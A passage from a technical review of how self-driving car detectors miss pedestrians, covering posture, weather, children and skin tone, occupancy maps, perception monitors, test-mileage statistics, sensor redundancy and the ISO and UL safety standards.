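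Larger studies of posture exist for 2D camera detectors. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.5%. The table shows how much the rate differed between groups.

| Pedestrians compared (2D camera) | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden, against visible | 21.1 points |
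| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden, against visible | 12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden, against visible | 4.7 points |
| Legs straight and together, against apart or bent | 6.8 points |
| Seen from the side, against from behind | 6.3 points |
| Seen from the side, against from the front | 3.0 points |

The first row describes people behind parked cars. The detectors do worst on people seen from the side, the view that matters most because these people are often crossing the road. The differences were in the same direction among people more than 110 pixels tall, so they aren't explained by people who look small because they are far away.

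A higher threshold can widen these gaps. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the threshold of the detector F2DNet from 0.25 to 0.75, the gap for people with their legs together grew from 2.9 to 10.8 points. Engineers who raise a threshold to remove false alarms should therefore break down the results by condition again.

The effect of low contrast depends on how one measures it. In *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, Smajić (2022) examined 21 factors with six 2D detectors, on simulated and real images, and judged from graphs that 16 of the factors limit performance. These included crowding and distance, but not contrast or contrast with the background. However, the sharpness of the person's outline was one of the four strongest factors, so a tester who sorts images only by overall contrast could wrongly conclude that camouflage is harmless.

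### Rain, fog, snow and darkness

Weather had little effect on the nuScenes results of Kuznietsov and colleagues, but the dataset contains almost no bad weather. Visibility never fell below 6.3 km, and fog means visibility of less than about 0.5 km, so a good nuScenes score doesn't measure how well a detector works in fog. Rain never exceeded 3.4 mm an hour, and heavy rain starts at about 6 mm an hour.

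Fog, rain and snow weaken a lidar's laser pulses, add false echoes and thin out the points on real objects, according to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026). A lidar normally reports only the clear peaks in the returning light. *Fog-FWL* (2026) found that in dense fog this step discards most of the reflections from objects, so part of the information is lost before detection begins. The physical fog in the paper's dataset was generated artificially, and the dataset's creators have not yet published detection results.

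*RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors on K-Radar, a dataset that does include severe weather. The table shows 3D average precision for saloon cars, in per cent:

| Detector | Normal | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN (lidar) | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| RTNH (radar) | 49.9 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| DPFT (camera and radar) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 |

The lidar detector loses more than half its score in heavy snow, while the radar detector loses about a tenth, which is good evidence for carrying both sensors. But two of the detectors do better in fog than in normal weather, and fog can't have helped the camera. The cars in the foggy recordings were probably easier to detect for some other reason, which is likely in a dataset with only 58 recorded sequences.

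A weather label is also a poor guide to what reached the sensor. *RAF* (2026) therefore sorts the K-Radar sequences by camera image into 21 clear, 28 partly obscured and 9 completely obscured.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, show that simply splitting results by weather can mislead. They tested how well five lidar detectors detected cars in two winter datasets, one from Michigan and one from Canada, and found that accuracy rose as the snow got heavier. Deleting the snowflakes from the Michigan data raised average precision by a mean of 6.7%, so falling snow did reduce accuracy there, but the upward trend remained.

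The explanation was that cars in the snowiest frames had more lidar points on them. Yang and Bos think settled snow makes a car bulkier and scatters back laser light that the paintwork would otherwise deflect. Pedestrians don't collect a thick layer of snow, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit for them. A fair test would compare people in snow with people in clear weather who are at the same distance and equally visible.

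Recordings of real fog and snow are scarce, so researchers often add simulated weather to clear recordings. KITTI-C, for example, applies 27 kinds of artificial corruption to KITTI. *Beyond the Snowflakes* points out that snow simulations mostly model falling flakes and leave out settled snow. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) supplements simulated fog with 442 real samples from DENSE, a dataset recorded over 10,000 km in northern Europe, where visibility in fog was 20 to 100 m. Even a small real sample can reveal that a simulation is too easy.

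The clearest figures on missed pedestrians in darkness come from 2D cameras. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on street images and found that the average miss rate for adults doubled from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night. The increase varied widely between detectors, with the miss rate rising from 4.5% to 6.8% for Cascade RCNN and from 28.6% to 63.4% for CSP.

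Kuznietsov and colleagues found that the time of day was more closely linked to misses for lidar than for cameras, even though lidar emits its own light and should be less affected by darkness. But with only 150 scenes, the time of a recording almost identifies the street, so the link may have little to do with light.

### Children, skin tone and wheelchair users

The study by Li and colleagues is best known for comparing groups of people. Annotators labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children and 16,070 as male or female. For skin tone, the team used existing labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K, a US driving dataset. All the images are 2D, and the labelled people are at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible.

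The detectors missed 23.8% of adults and 43.9% of children on average. The paper reports this difference as "20.14% higher", meaning percentage points. In relative terms, children were 85% more likely than adults to be missed. The ratio was larger for the best detectors. Cascade RCNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, about five times the rate. Children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30.

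Children are probably missed more often than adults because they are smaller and fill fewer pixels, but a car needs the same distance to stop for either. Earlier work with older detectors, cited by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, also found that children were missed 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. An early version of the Li paper had the title "Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street", and *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises the work that way. In the final version, the average miss rate was 30.2% for people with light skin and 29.7% for people with dark skin. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant difference, and all three missed people with light skin more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The night comparison includes only about 119 people with dark skin, too few to rule out a modest gap in either direction.

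An earlier study by Wilson and colleagues did find lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* hypothesizes that newer transformer networks might be less sensitive to skin tone because they can process the whole person at once. Li and colleagues found no difference between men and women by day, but at night the detectors missed women more often, by 3.4 points.

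Whether these gaps persist with lidar is still largely unknown. Skin tone should affect lidar less, because lidar measures shape, but size still matters. A child 1.1 m tall and 0.3 m wide presents about 40% of the area of an adult 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide, so the child returns about as many points as an adult 1.6 times as far away.

Kuznietsov and colleagues included children among their factors, but they ranked factors by measures such as correlation and did not publish miss rates by age. A correlation can be weak even when a small group is missed much more often than others. In the Li data, children are 2.9% of the labelled pedestrians, so even a 20-point gap in miss rates between children and adults corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08. To settle the question, someone would have to publish lidar miss rates for children and adults at equal distances.

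There is even less evidence for wheelchair users. Neither Li and colleagues nor Khoshkdahan and colleagues labelled them, and the nuScenes benchmark excludes them. Wheelchair users sit low, so a parked car can easily hide them, and their outline differs from that of a person on foot. A developer therefore can't assume that a pedestrian miss rate applies to them, and needs to record and count them separately.

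### Obstacles without a class

A detector can report only the classes it has learned. Fallen cargo, a chain across an entrance or pipes sticking out from a lorry may match none of them. Occupancy estimation avoids the problem by asking only whether a piece of space is filled. The software divides the surroundings into cells and gives each a probability of being occupied. With every measurement it updates the cell's log-odds:

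new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that a cell is occupied, based on the current measurement alone. Suppose a laser reflection from inside the cell gives p = 0.7, and a beam that passes through gives p = 0.4. Starting from even odds, three reflections raise the probability that the cell is occupied to 93%, and the car can then avoid the object without knowing what it is.

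If a chain hangs in the cell so that one beam hits it and nine pass through, the log-odds are 0.85 − 9 × 0.41 ≈ −2.8. That is a 6% probability that the cell is occupied, so the map shows free space. Engineers could let a few reflections outweigh any number of passing beams, but then raindrops, dust and exhaust fumes would also be mapped as obstacles.

Some objects return no reflection because they lie between the lidar's beams. The lidar that recorded the KITTI dataset has rows of beams about 0.4° apart on average, which leaves gaps of 21 cm at a distance of 30 m. A plank lying on the road can fit between two rows. Even if a beam hits the plank, software that removes road-surface points from the data may remove the plank's points too.

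A map that shows only the ground plan can't handle overhanging loads, such as pipes, without creating another problem. If the map leaves out high points, the car misses the load, but if it includes them, the car also brakes for bridges. A 3D grid solves this if the planner compares the height of the free space with the height of the car.

Neural networks can also estimate occupancy from camera images, but they are usually trained on merged lidar scans. If the lidar missed the chain, the network learns that the space is empty.

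A stricter approach is to drive only where the sensors have confirmed free space and to treat everything else as possibly blocked. This protects better against unknown objects, but the car will slow down for every blind corner. Detecting an object isn't always enough, because the car may also need to know how it is moving. In Tempe, the software classified an object as "other" and treated it as stationary. An occupancy map without movement estimates will lead to the same mistake with a loose wheel or an animal.

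### Monitors that watch for bad conditions

Testing will not find every triggering condition, so some cars also run a monitor that estimates whether perception is currently reliable. Salvi and colleagues distinguish three types of monitor, which check the input for problems such as blurred images, check whether the output is plausible, or track activity inside the network. When a monitor raises an alarm, the car can pull over, or slow down until it can stop within the distance at which it reliably detects obstacles.

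Their own monitor learns from the conditions in which a 2D camera detector has missed cars. It sorted the BDD100K images into ten groups using weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. The detector was unreliable in two of them: some dark images of city streets on clear nights, and some images of city streets under an overcast sky. An engineer can read these groups and exclude the unreliable ones from the operational design domain, which is an advantage over a monitor that only outputs a number.

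The monitor performed poorly as an alarm. It flagged about 3% of images from the remaining conditions. The detector had missed something in 55% of the flagged images, compared with 41% of all images, so an alarm was somewhat informative. But the monitor caught none of the dangerous cases in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. A neural network used as a monitor caught most of them, but it also raised a false alarm on 77% of images, and a car that slowed down that often would be useless. The test contained only about a dozen dangerous misses, so the exact ranking of the monitors means little.

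Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can improve safety with little loss of availability. There is strong evidence that the loss is small, but the measured safety gain was zero for the dangerous misses. This may be because the monitor's inputs, weather and brightness, describe a whole image, and a detector can overlook one dark car in a scene where it finds all the others. A monitor that compares sensors is more likely to catch such a miss, for instance by raising an alarm when the lidar detects something solid in the lane and the camera detector reports no box there.

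## How much test data a claim about rare misses needs

Splitting results by condition leaves less data for each one, and the most dangerous misses are already rare. The motorway model of Oboril and colleagues starts from a target crash rate and allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses an hour, or one every 200,000 hours. Driving 10,000 hours without such a miss is weak evidence that a car meets this limit, because a car with ten times the allowed rate would do the same 61% of the time.

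### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest p they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 encounters without a miss, the miss rate could therefore still be 1%. For a rate λ per hour, the probability of T clean hours is e^(−λT), which gives

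T = 3/λ = 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁶) = 600,000 hours

The test would take 68 years with one car driving day and night, or 600 days with 100 cars each driving ten hours a day. ISO 21448 contains the same formula, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that the standard's example uses only 67% confidence. The lower confidence level shortens the test to about 220,000 hours, but a car exactly at the limit would then pass one time in three.

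The 600,000 hours must contain no severe misses. Allowing one miss requires 950,000 hours, and allowing two requires 1.26 million. Engineers have to choose how many misses to allow before the test starts, because extending it after a miss gives a car that exceeds the permitted miss rate a second chance to pass by luck. Even a car with half the permitted miss rate passes the 600,000-hour test only 22% of the time, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74% of the time.

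A car that passes a test at 95% confidence can be less than 95% likely to meet the limit. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which only 20% of the systems tested are good enough, and half of those pass. Out of 100 systems, 10 good ones pass, but so do 4 of the 80 bad ones (5%). This means that 4 of the 14 systems released, almost 30%, are not good enough.

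### From misses to fatal crashes

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, concluded that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. That would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years.

The lower end follows from the zero-failure bound. At about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate at the time, matching human drivers takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. Showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers is much harder, because the test has to separate two similar rates. If a car that really is 20% better should have an 80% chance of passing, the test takes about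 11 billion miles. (Driverless fleets have since driven far enough for some comparisons of crash rates, which a later section covers.)

By comparison, 600,000 hours at 100 km/h is 37 million miles. Counting misses is quicker than counting crashes because misses are more frequent. In the motorway model, directly proving a rate of no more than one crash per million hours would take 3 million hours, five times as long. The saving depends on an uncertain estimate that one severe miss in five leads to a crash. Under ISO 21448's method, engineers can estimate both the miss rate and this fraction at 97.5% confidence to get at least 95% overall, which raises the test from 600,000 to about 740,000 hours.

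Unlike a fatal crash, a miss goes unnoticed unless someone checks the recording. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated the cost of this checking in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They started from Germany's rate of one death per 250 million km, required the car to be at least ten times safer, and allowed perception to account for at most half of the risk. Even with only one labelled frame for every 10 m driven, the test would need 1.5 trillion frames. If each frame took five minutes to label at the minimum wage, the labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

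### Why frames from one drive are not independent

The bound holds only for independent observations, but misses in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, as in the stopped-car example. A dataset with 6,000 frames may therefore be too small to verify a miss rate of 0.05%.

Berk and colleagues distinguish two causes of dependence between errors. A dark object that reflects little laser light, a gust of rain or a low sun affects the sensor for a few seconds, so an error in one frame makes an error in the next likely. Weather lasts minutes or hours and changes the error rate of a whole drive. To account for the short effects, they count runs of errors instead of single frames, because rare runs far apart are nearly independent. To account for weather, they divide the test time according to how often each kind occurs. In their example, snow, which makes up 5% of the weather, gets 960,000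 of 19.2 million test hours.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much information the dependence removes:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames in each recording, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same recording. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames from 150 scenes, or 40 per scene. These frames give as much information as about 1,200 independent frames if ρ = 0.1, and fewer than 300 if ρ = 0.5.

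Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains after 10 m of driving. That assumption is optimistic for the unusual stopped cars described earlier, which the detector misses in every frame.

### Does a limit met in one condition hold in another?

Patel and Jung examined this problem in practice in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026). They asked, for example, whether a detector that keeps its error rate within a limit at close range also does so at long range. The limit capped the share of wrong detections among the car detections that the detector passes on, averaged over frames. A detection counted as wrong if its box didn't match any labelled car well enough.

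Patel and Jung's detector combined four PointPillars networks and reported a car only if at least three of them detected it. It then discarded uncertain detections, measuring uncertainty either by how much the networks disagreed about the box or by how low their confidence was that a car was there. Patel and Jung chose the cut-off on data from one condition, so that the error rate stayed within the limit at 95% confidence. They then applied the same cut-off to another condition and calculated a confidence interval for the error rate there. They counted the limit as met if the whole interval lay below it, as exceeded if the whole interval lay above it, and the result as inconclusive otherwise.

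The researchers fixed three target limits in advance, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and added looser limits of 5% and 10% to see where the test could give a result. They repeated everything on five random divisions of the same recordings. For each limit, the table shows the number of divisions on which it failed when each frame was counted as independent, using whichever uncertainty measure did worse.

| Change of condition | Share of detections that are wrong | Failures at 1% limit | Failures at 10% limit |
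|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% → 76% | 1 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% → 51% | 0 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 33% → 42% | 0 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% → 55% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A limit met in easy conditions may therefore fail in harder ones. The 1% limit also failed in three of five divisions when going from far to near on nuScenes, even though near is the easier condition. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because Patel and Jung used a separately trained detector for each dataset, so the detector changes along with the city and the sensor.

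Some failures did not show up in the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well an uncertainty value separates right detections from wrong ones (1 is perfect). It rose from 0.75 on nuScenes to 0.91 on KITTI, yet the limit failed because uncertainty values were generally lower on KITTI. The cut-off from nuScenes therefore let through about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%.

Of the 240 results counted by frame, 168 gave a clear answer. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence as one observation, only five did, all of them on nuScenes at the 10% limit. So few did because, under the zero-failure bound, a 1% limit takes at least 299 independent sequences to choose a cut-off and another 368 to test it. The test needs more because its interval allows an error of only 2.5% on each side. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences and KITTI's has 45, so neither is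 large enough to verify any of the target limits. The rain test had at most 12 sequences, and even if none contained an error, they would show only that the error rate is below about 26%.

Counting whole sequences instead of frames is strict, since a 20-second drive contains more information than one frame. But a safety case cannot rely on the frame count until someone measures how much more information the drive contains.

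The limit also doesn't measure missed cars. A frame in which the detector passes on no detections counts as having no errors, so a detector that reports nothing would meet the limit. In Patel and Jung's results, where a transferred cut-off met the 1% limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections and sometimes almost none. On nuScenes, the vote among the four networks had already lost 60% of the labelled cars. Patel and Jung call for a second target, on the share of real cars reaching the planner. This would cover missed cars, but it needs its own independent sequences under the same bound.

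### Two sensor channels instead of one

Mobileye proposed a way to avoid most of the test driving. Its researchers argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that a car should have several perception systems, each built separately on different technology. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives the numbers. If a camera system and a separate radar and lidar system each fail dangerously once in 10⁴ hours, and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 10⁸ hours. Testing each channel takes 30,000 clean hours at 95% confidence, while proving even 10⁷ hours for the complete car would take 30 million. (Weast puts 10 million hours at 30 mph at 30 billion miles, but it is 300 million.)

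Multiplying the two rates treats any two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. Most last only seconds, so truly independent channels would do even better than 10⁸ hours. Shared failures are the real weakness, as with the pedestrians behind parked vans in the earlier example. Suppose 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both:

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 + (10⁻⁴ × 0.99)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour

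The first term is now 100 times larger than the second.

| Share of failures that affect both channels | Time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

Reaching 10⁷ hours requires that fewer than one failure in 1,000 be shared. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving such a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the complete car directly, so the saving in test data disappears unless engineers can establish independence another way.

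The 2017 paper addresses part of this objection. It says that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but argues that they would rarely make the same mistake because the camera would miss objects while the lidar would report objects that aren't there. Fog can also hide real objects from lidar, though, so both sensors may miss the same pedestrian.

Measurements on nuScenes show that camera and lidar detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their misses were independent. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one of each on the same scenes. The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%. With independent misses, both detectors would have missed 29.4% of pedestrians, but the actual share was 37.1%. For all objects within 10 m, the expected share was 2.9% and the actual share was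 5.2%. At that distance, the lidar detector missed 16% of all objects, but 28% of those the camera detector missed.

These rates include people hidden from every sensor, and many of the misses would not endanger anyone. They don't measure how often rare, dangerous misses occur in both channels at once. But the correlation between the channels' misses within 10 m is about 0.16, and if it were the same for rare failures, adding a second channel would make those failures only about six times rarer.

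Training separate networks on the same kind of sensor data helps even less. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters, and the correlation between the networks' errors was 0.58 even with different training images and designs. Viewing a 3D shape from different directions reduced the correlation further, but not enough. These are toy tasks, and real cameras and lidars differ more than two views of a digit, but the results are a good reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

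Redundancy can also increase false alarms. A car that brakes whenever either of two channels reports a pedestrian will brake for the false detections of both. Requiring two of three channels to agree removes many false detections, but two channels with the same blind spot can both miss a pedestrian that the third detects, and the car then won't brake.

### Simulating the detector's errors

A perception error model is a statistical substitute for the sensors and detector. It takes the true positions of everyone on a simulated street, removes some people, shifts others, and passes the result to the car's planner. A good model makes misses more likely for distant or partly hidden people and lets a miss last for several frames. The earlier car-following simulation used a simple version in which perception dropped out at random.

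Simulating with a perception error model takes much less computing power than generating artificial images and laser points, so engineers can simulate millions of hours. But the model's miss rate comes from recordings of the real detector. If those recordings cover 1,000 hours, they will probably not include a dangerous miss that occurs once in 200,000 hours, and more simulation will not reveal it. Perception error models are therefore useful for estimating how often a miss leads to a crash, but they cannot establish how often the detector misses someone.

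### Driving where misses are likely

Importance sampling means testing more often in difficult conditions and correcting for it afterwards. If wet, unlit roads make up 2% of normal driving but 50% of the test, each miss on those roads counts as 0.02/0.50 = 0.04 of a miss.

Testing only on difficult roads could take far fewer hours. If every dangerous miss happened on wet, unlit roads, and those roads made up 2% of driving, the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of all driving would allow 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour on them. Testers could verify this in 12,000 hours instead of 600,000. But they would also have to show that the other 98% of driving adds no misses, which would again require a very long test. The method therefore works well only for dangers testers already know about. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no published work that uses difficult test routes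 to justify a specific reduction in mileage.

Extreme value analysis, another shortcut, extrapolates from near misses to collisions. In studies of ordinary driving, its estimates agreed with crash statistics and needed far less mileage, but they depended heavily on how researchers measured a near miss. The method also assumes that near misses and collisions lie on one continuous scale, with collisions at the extreme end, but a car whose detector never reports a certain kind of pedestrian may hit one without any earlier warning signs.

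### Counting the hours of an earlier version

Developers update their software long before it has driven 600,000 hours. If they restarted the count with each update, they could never finish the test, so they want to count some of the driving done by earlier versions.

Bayesian statistics can combine earlier driving with new test results. The engineer states in advance which error rates seem plausible, then updates that belief with the test results. If the previous version drove 400,000 hours without a dangerous miss and the engineer counts them all, the new version needs only 200,000 more. But a small change to a neural network can create a miss that the old version never made, and there is no accepted method for deciding how many of the old hours still count. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post about Kalra and Paddock's calculation, adds that confidence after safe driving depends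 heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

Even a starting belief meant to be neutral affects the result. For a target of 10⁻⁷ errors an hour, Berk and colleagues calculate that 19.2 million error-free hours are needed, while the zero-failure bound gives 30 million. The difference comes entirely from their starting belief, which gives extra weight to very low error rates. A starting belief that gives all rates equal weight also results in 30 million hours, and is easier to defend when nobody has relevant earlier data.

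Replaying old recordings through the new software is more convincing because it tests the new version itself. This works if only the software has changed, since a new or repositioned sensor would have recorded different data.

### Errors in the labels

All these calculations assume that testers know when the detector has missed someone. In practice they rely on annotators, who also make mistakes.

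Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the test data and the detector misses 20 of them, or 0.2%. The annotators overlook ten of the same 20, perhaps because they are dark figures in deep shade. The annotators also draw 30 boxes around things that are not people, such as shop-window dummies, and the detector correctly ignores these. The scoring program therefore counts 10 + 30 = 40 misses among 9,990 + 30 = 10,020 labels, or 0.4%, although 30 of the 40 are labelling errors.

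A reviewer can inspect the 40 cases and remove the dummies. That leaves ten misses, or 0.1%, which is half the true rate. The review won't find the other ten people, because neither the detector nor the annotators marked them. Reviewing reported misses therefore corrects only the errors that make the detector look worse than it is. To find people the annotators missed, someone has to relabel a sample of frames from scratch, ideally with help from a sensor that the detector doesn't use.

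Patel and Jung's study may contain errors of this kind. At one cut-off, 1,536 of the KITTI detections counted as wrong were in view of the camera but had little or no overlap with any labelled object. Some may be real cars that the annotators missed, but nobody has checked how many.

### Estimating miss rates without labels

If testers didn't need labels, customers' cars could collect the data. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would record 600,000 hours in six days. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) developed a statistical method for inferring each sensor's reliability without labels, from how often redundant sensors agree.

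The basic idea is similar to how biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals in two rounds. Suppose a camera detects 900 people, a lidar detects 950, and 855 of these are the same people. The lidar found 855 of the camera's 900, so it misses about 5% of people. The camera found 855 of the lidar's 950, so it misses about 10%. If the two sensors' misses are independent, there were 900 × 950 / 855 = 1,000 people, and both sensors missed the same five.

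Suppose 50 people, instead of five, were hidden from both sensors. The recorded data and the estimates would be the same, but the true share missed by both would be 4.8% rather than 0.5%. A more elaborate model can allow for shared misses, but it still depends on an assumption about people no sensor detected.

Tests against labelled data have given mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) compared five sensors with overlapping views and got estimates of the right order of magnitude. On Waymo data, *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) came close to the true values, but only with some settings of the method, and a developer without labels would not know which settings to trust.

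The method can show that one sensor is getting worse, but it can't verify a limit of a few misses per million hours. If every sensor misses a person, the miss will show up only in tests where the person's position is already known, such as closed-course tests with dummies.

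## Writing the requirements and the safety case under ISO and UL standards

Developers cannot afford enough test driving to verify a limit of a few misses per million hours, so they combine test results with other evidence, such as a hazard analysis and a record of how they chose their training data. They present this evidence in one structured argument, called the safety case. Five documents guide this work for self-driving cars. All are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and none sets a limit on how often a detector may miss a pedestrian.

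| Document | Current edition | What the developer has to show | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in electronics or software are unlikely to cause harm | How well the fault-free system must see |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Misses by a working system pose no unreasonable risk | The acceptable crash rate, and how to show that the car meets it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | The neural network and its data meet safety requirements derived from those of the vehicle | The requirements and their limits |
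| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | The whole automated driving system is safe enough, before and after release | The risk criterion |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | A complete safety case supports driving without human supervision | The pass marks |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has marked its documents from 2022, 2024 and 2025 for revision. It is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. The working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* will replace the 2018 text of that part.

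### Why a missed pedestrian is not a fault

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electronics and software. Developers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity (how badly it could hurt someone, from 1 to 3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, from 1 to 4) and controllability (how hard it would be for the driver or others to prevent the harm, from 1 to 3). A table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The table gives the same result as adding the ratings, with a total of 7 giving ASIL A, 8 giving B, 9 giving C and 10 giving D, the strictest. Hazards that total less than 7 need only ordinary quality management.

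Suppose a fault that stops a car from braking for pedestrians has a severity of 3 and an exposure of 3. If an attentive driver can nearly always brake instead, controllability is 1, and the total of 7 gives ASIL A. Without a driver, controllability is 3, and the total of 9 gives ASIL C.

The level determines how strictly engineers must design, review and test the part. It sets a target failure rate only for hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware faults should violate the safety goal less than once in 10⁸ hours. That target covers a broken chip, but not a network that runs as trained and overlooks someone in a dark coat. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it. ISO 26262 therefore applies if the car misses a pedestrian because a memory error corrupted the network, but not if an intact network misses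 her, since nothing has deviated from the design. In Tempe, too, the driving system reported no sensor fault.

ISO acknowledges that such a weakness could be called a design fault. Engineers usually fix a design fault by finding and correcting the wrong line of code, but a neural network has no line that determines which pedestrians it misses.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers misses by a working detector. It describes harm as the result of a chain of events. A triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a weakness in the system, and the car behaves dangerously. A person in the way is hurt if nobody regains control in time.

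The weakness may lie in performance, as when a detector misses people against the sun. It may also lie in the specification, as when Uber's designers did not have the software predict that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. More training images can help with poor performance but cannot correct a wrong specification, and a car that meets a wrong specification will pass every test that engineers derive from it.

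Developers classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They test the car in the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones using the methods described earlier and add any they find to the known group. If too much risk remains, they can improve the system, restrict where and when it drives, or, if the car has a driver, have the system hand over control.

Developers start with an acceptance criterion, which defines what level of risk is reasonable. ISO gives the example of "one accident per X km", taken from traffic statistics, and leaves X to the developer. A criterion can also be qualitative, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. A validation target is a value that developers use to argue that the car meets the criterion. In the motorway model of Oboril and colleagues, the acceptance criterion would be one crash per million hours, which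 allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses an hour. A matching validation target would be 600,000 hours of driving without a severe miss.

The detector's engineers mostly need the limit on misses. ISO 21448 calls such limits "performance targets" but does not define the term, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* points out. The standard's statistical example also assumes a single environment, so it is little help with a detector that works well by day and badly at night.

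### Requirements for the neural network

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI components. It includes a method for deriving safety requirements for the component and a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and design to maintenance. For example, if a car has to handle children at dusk, an assessor should be able to trace that requirement to a limit on the detector, then to a set of images of children at dusk, and then to a test result.

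In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO explains that the document contains no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because AI has too many uses in cars and the technology changes too quickly. Instead, each project uses the document to build its own safety argument. ISO's reasons are fair grounds for not setting one miss rate for every vehicle. But without a set rate, two developers can both follow ISO/PAS 8800 and allow miss rates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

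Under ISO/PAS 8800, when an AI system meets its requirements for only part of the possible inputs, its developers must identify this and report it to the team responsible for the surrounding system. If a detector meets its requirements on dry roads but not in heavy rain, the vehicle team then has to act, for example by adding a radar, lowering the car's speed in rain or excluding heavy rain from the operational design domain.

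### The case for the whole vehicle

A car with a good detector can still be unsafe if its tracker or planner handles the detections badly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, therefore covers the complete automated driving system. It requires developers to define a criterion for acceptable risk, but gives numerical criteria only as examples. It exempts systems already in operation or development when it was published in April 2025, which probably includes many of the robotaxis now on the road.

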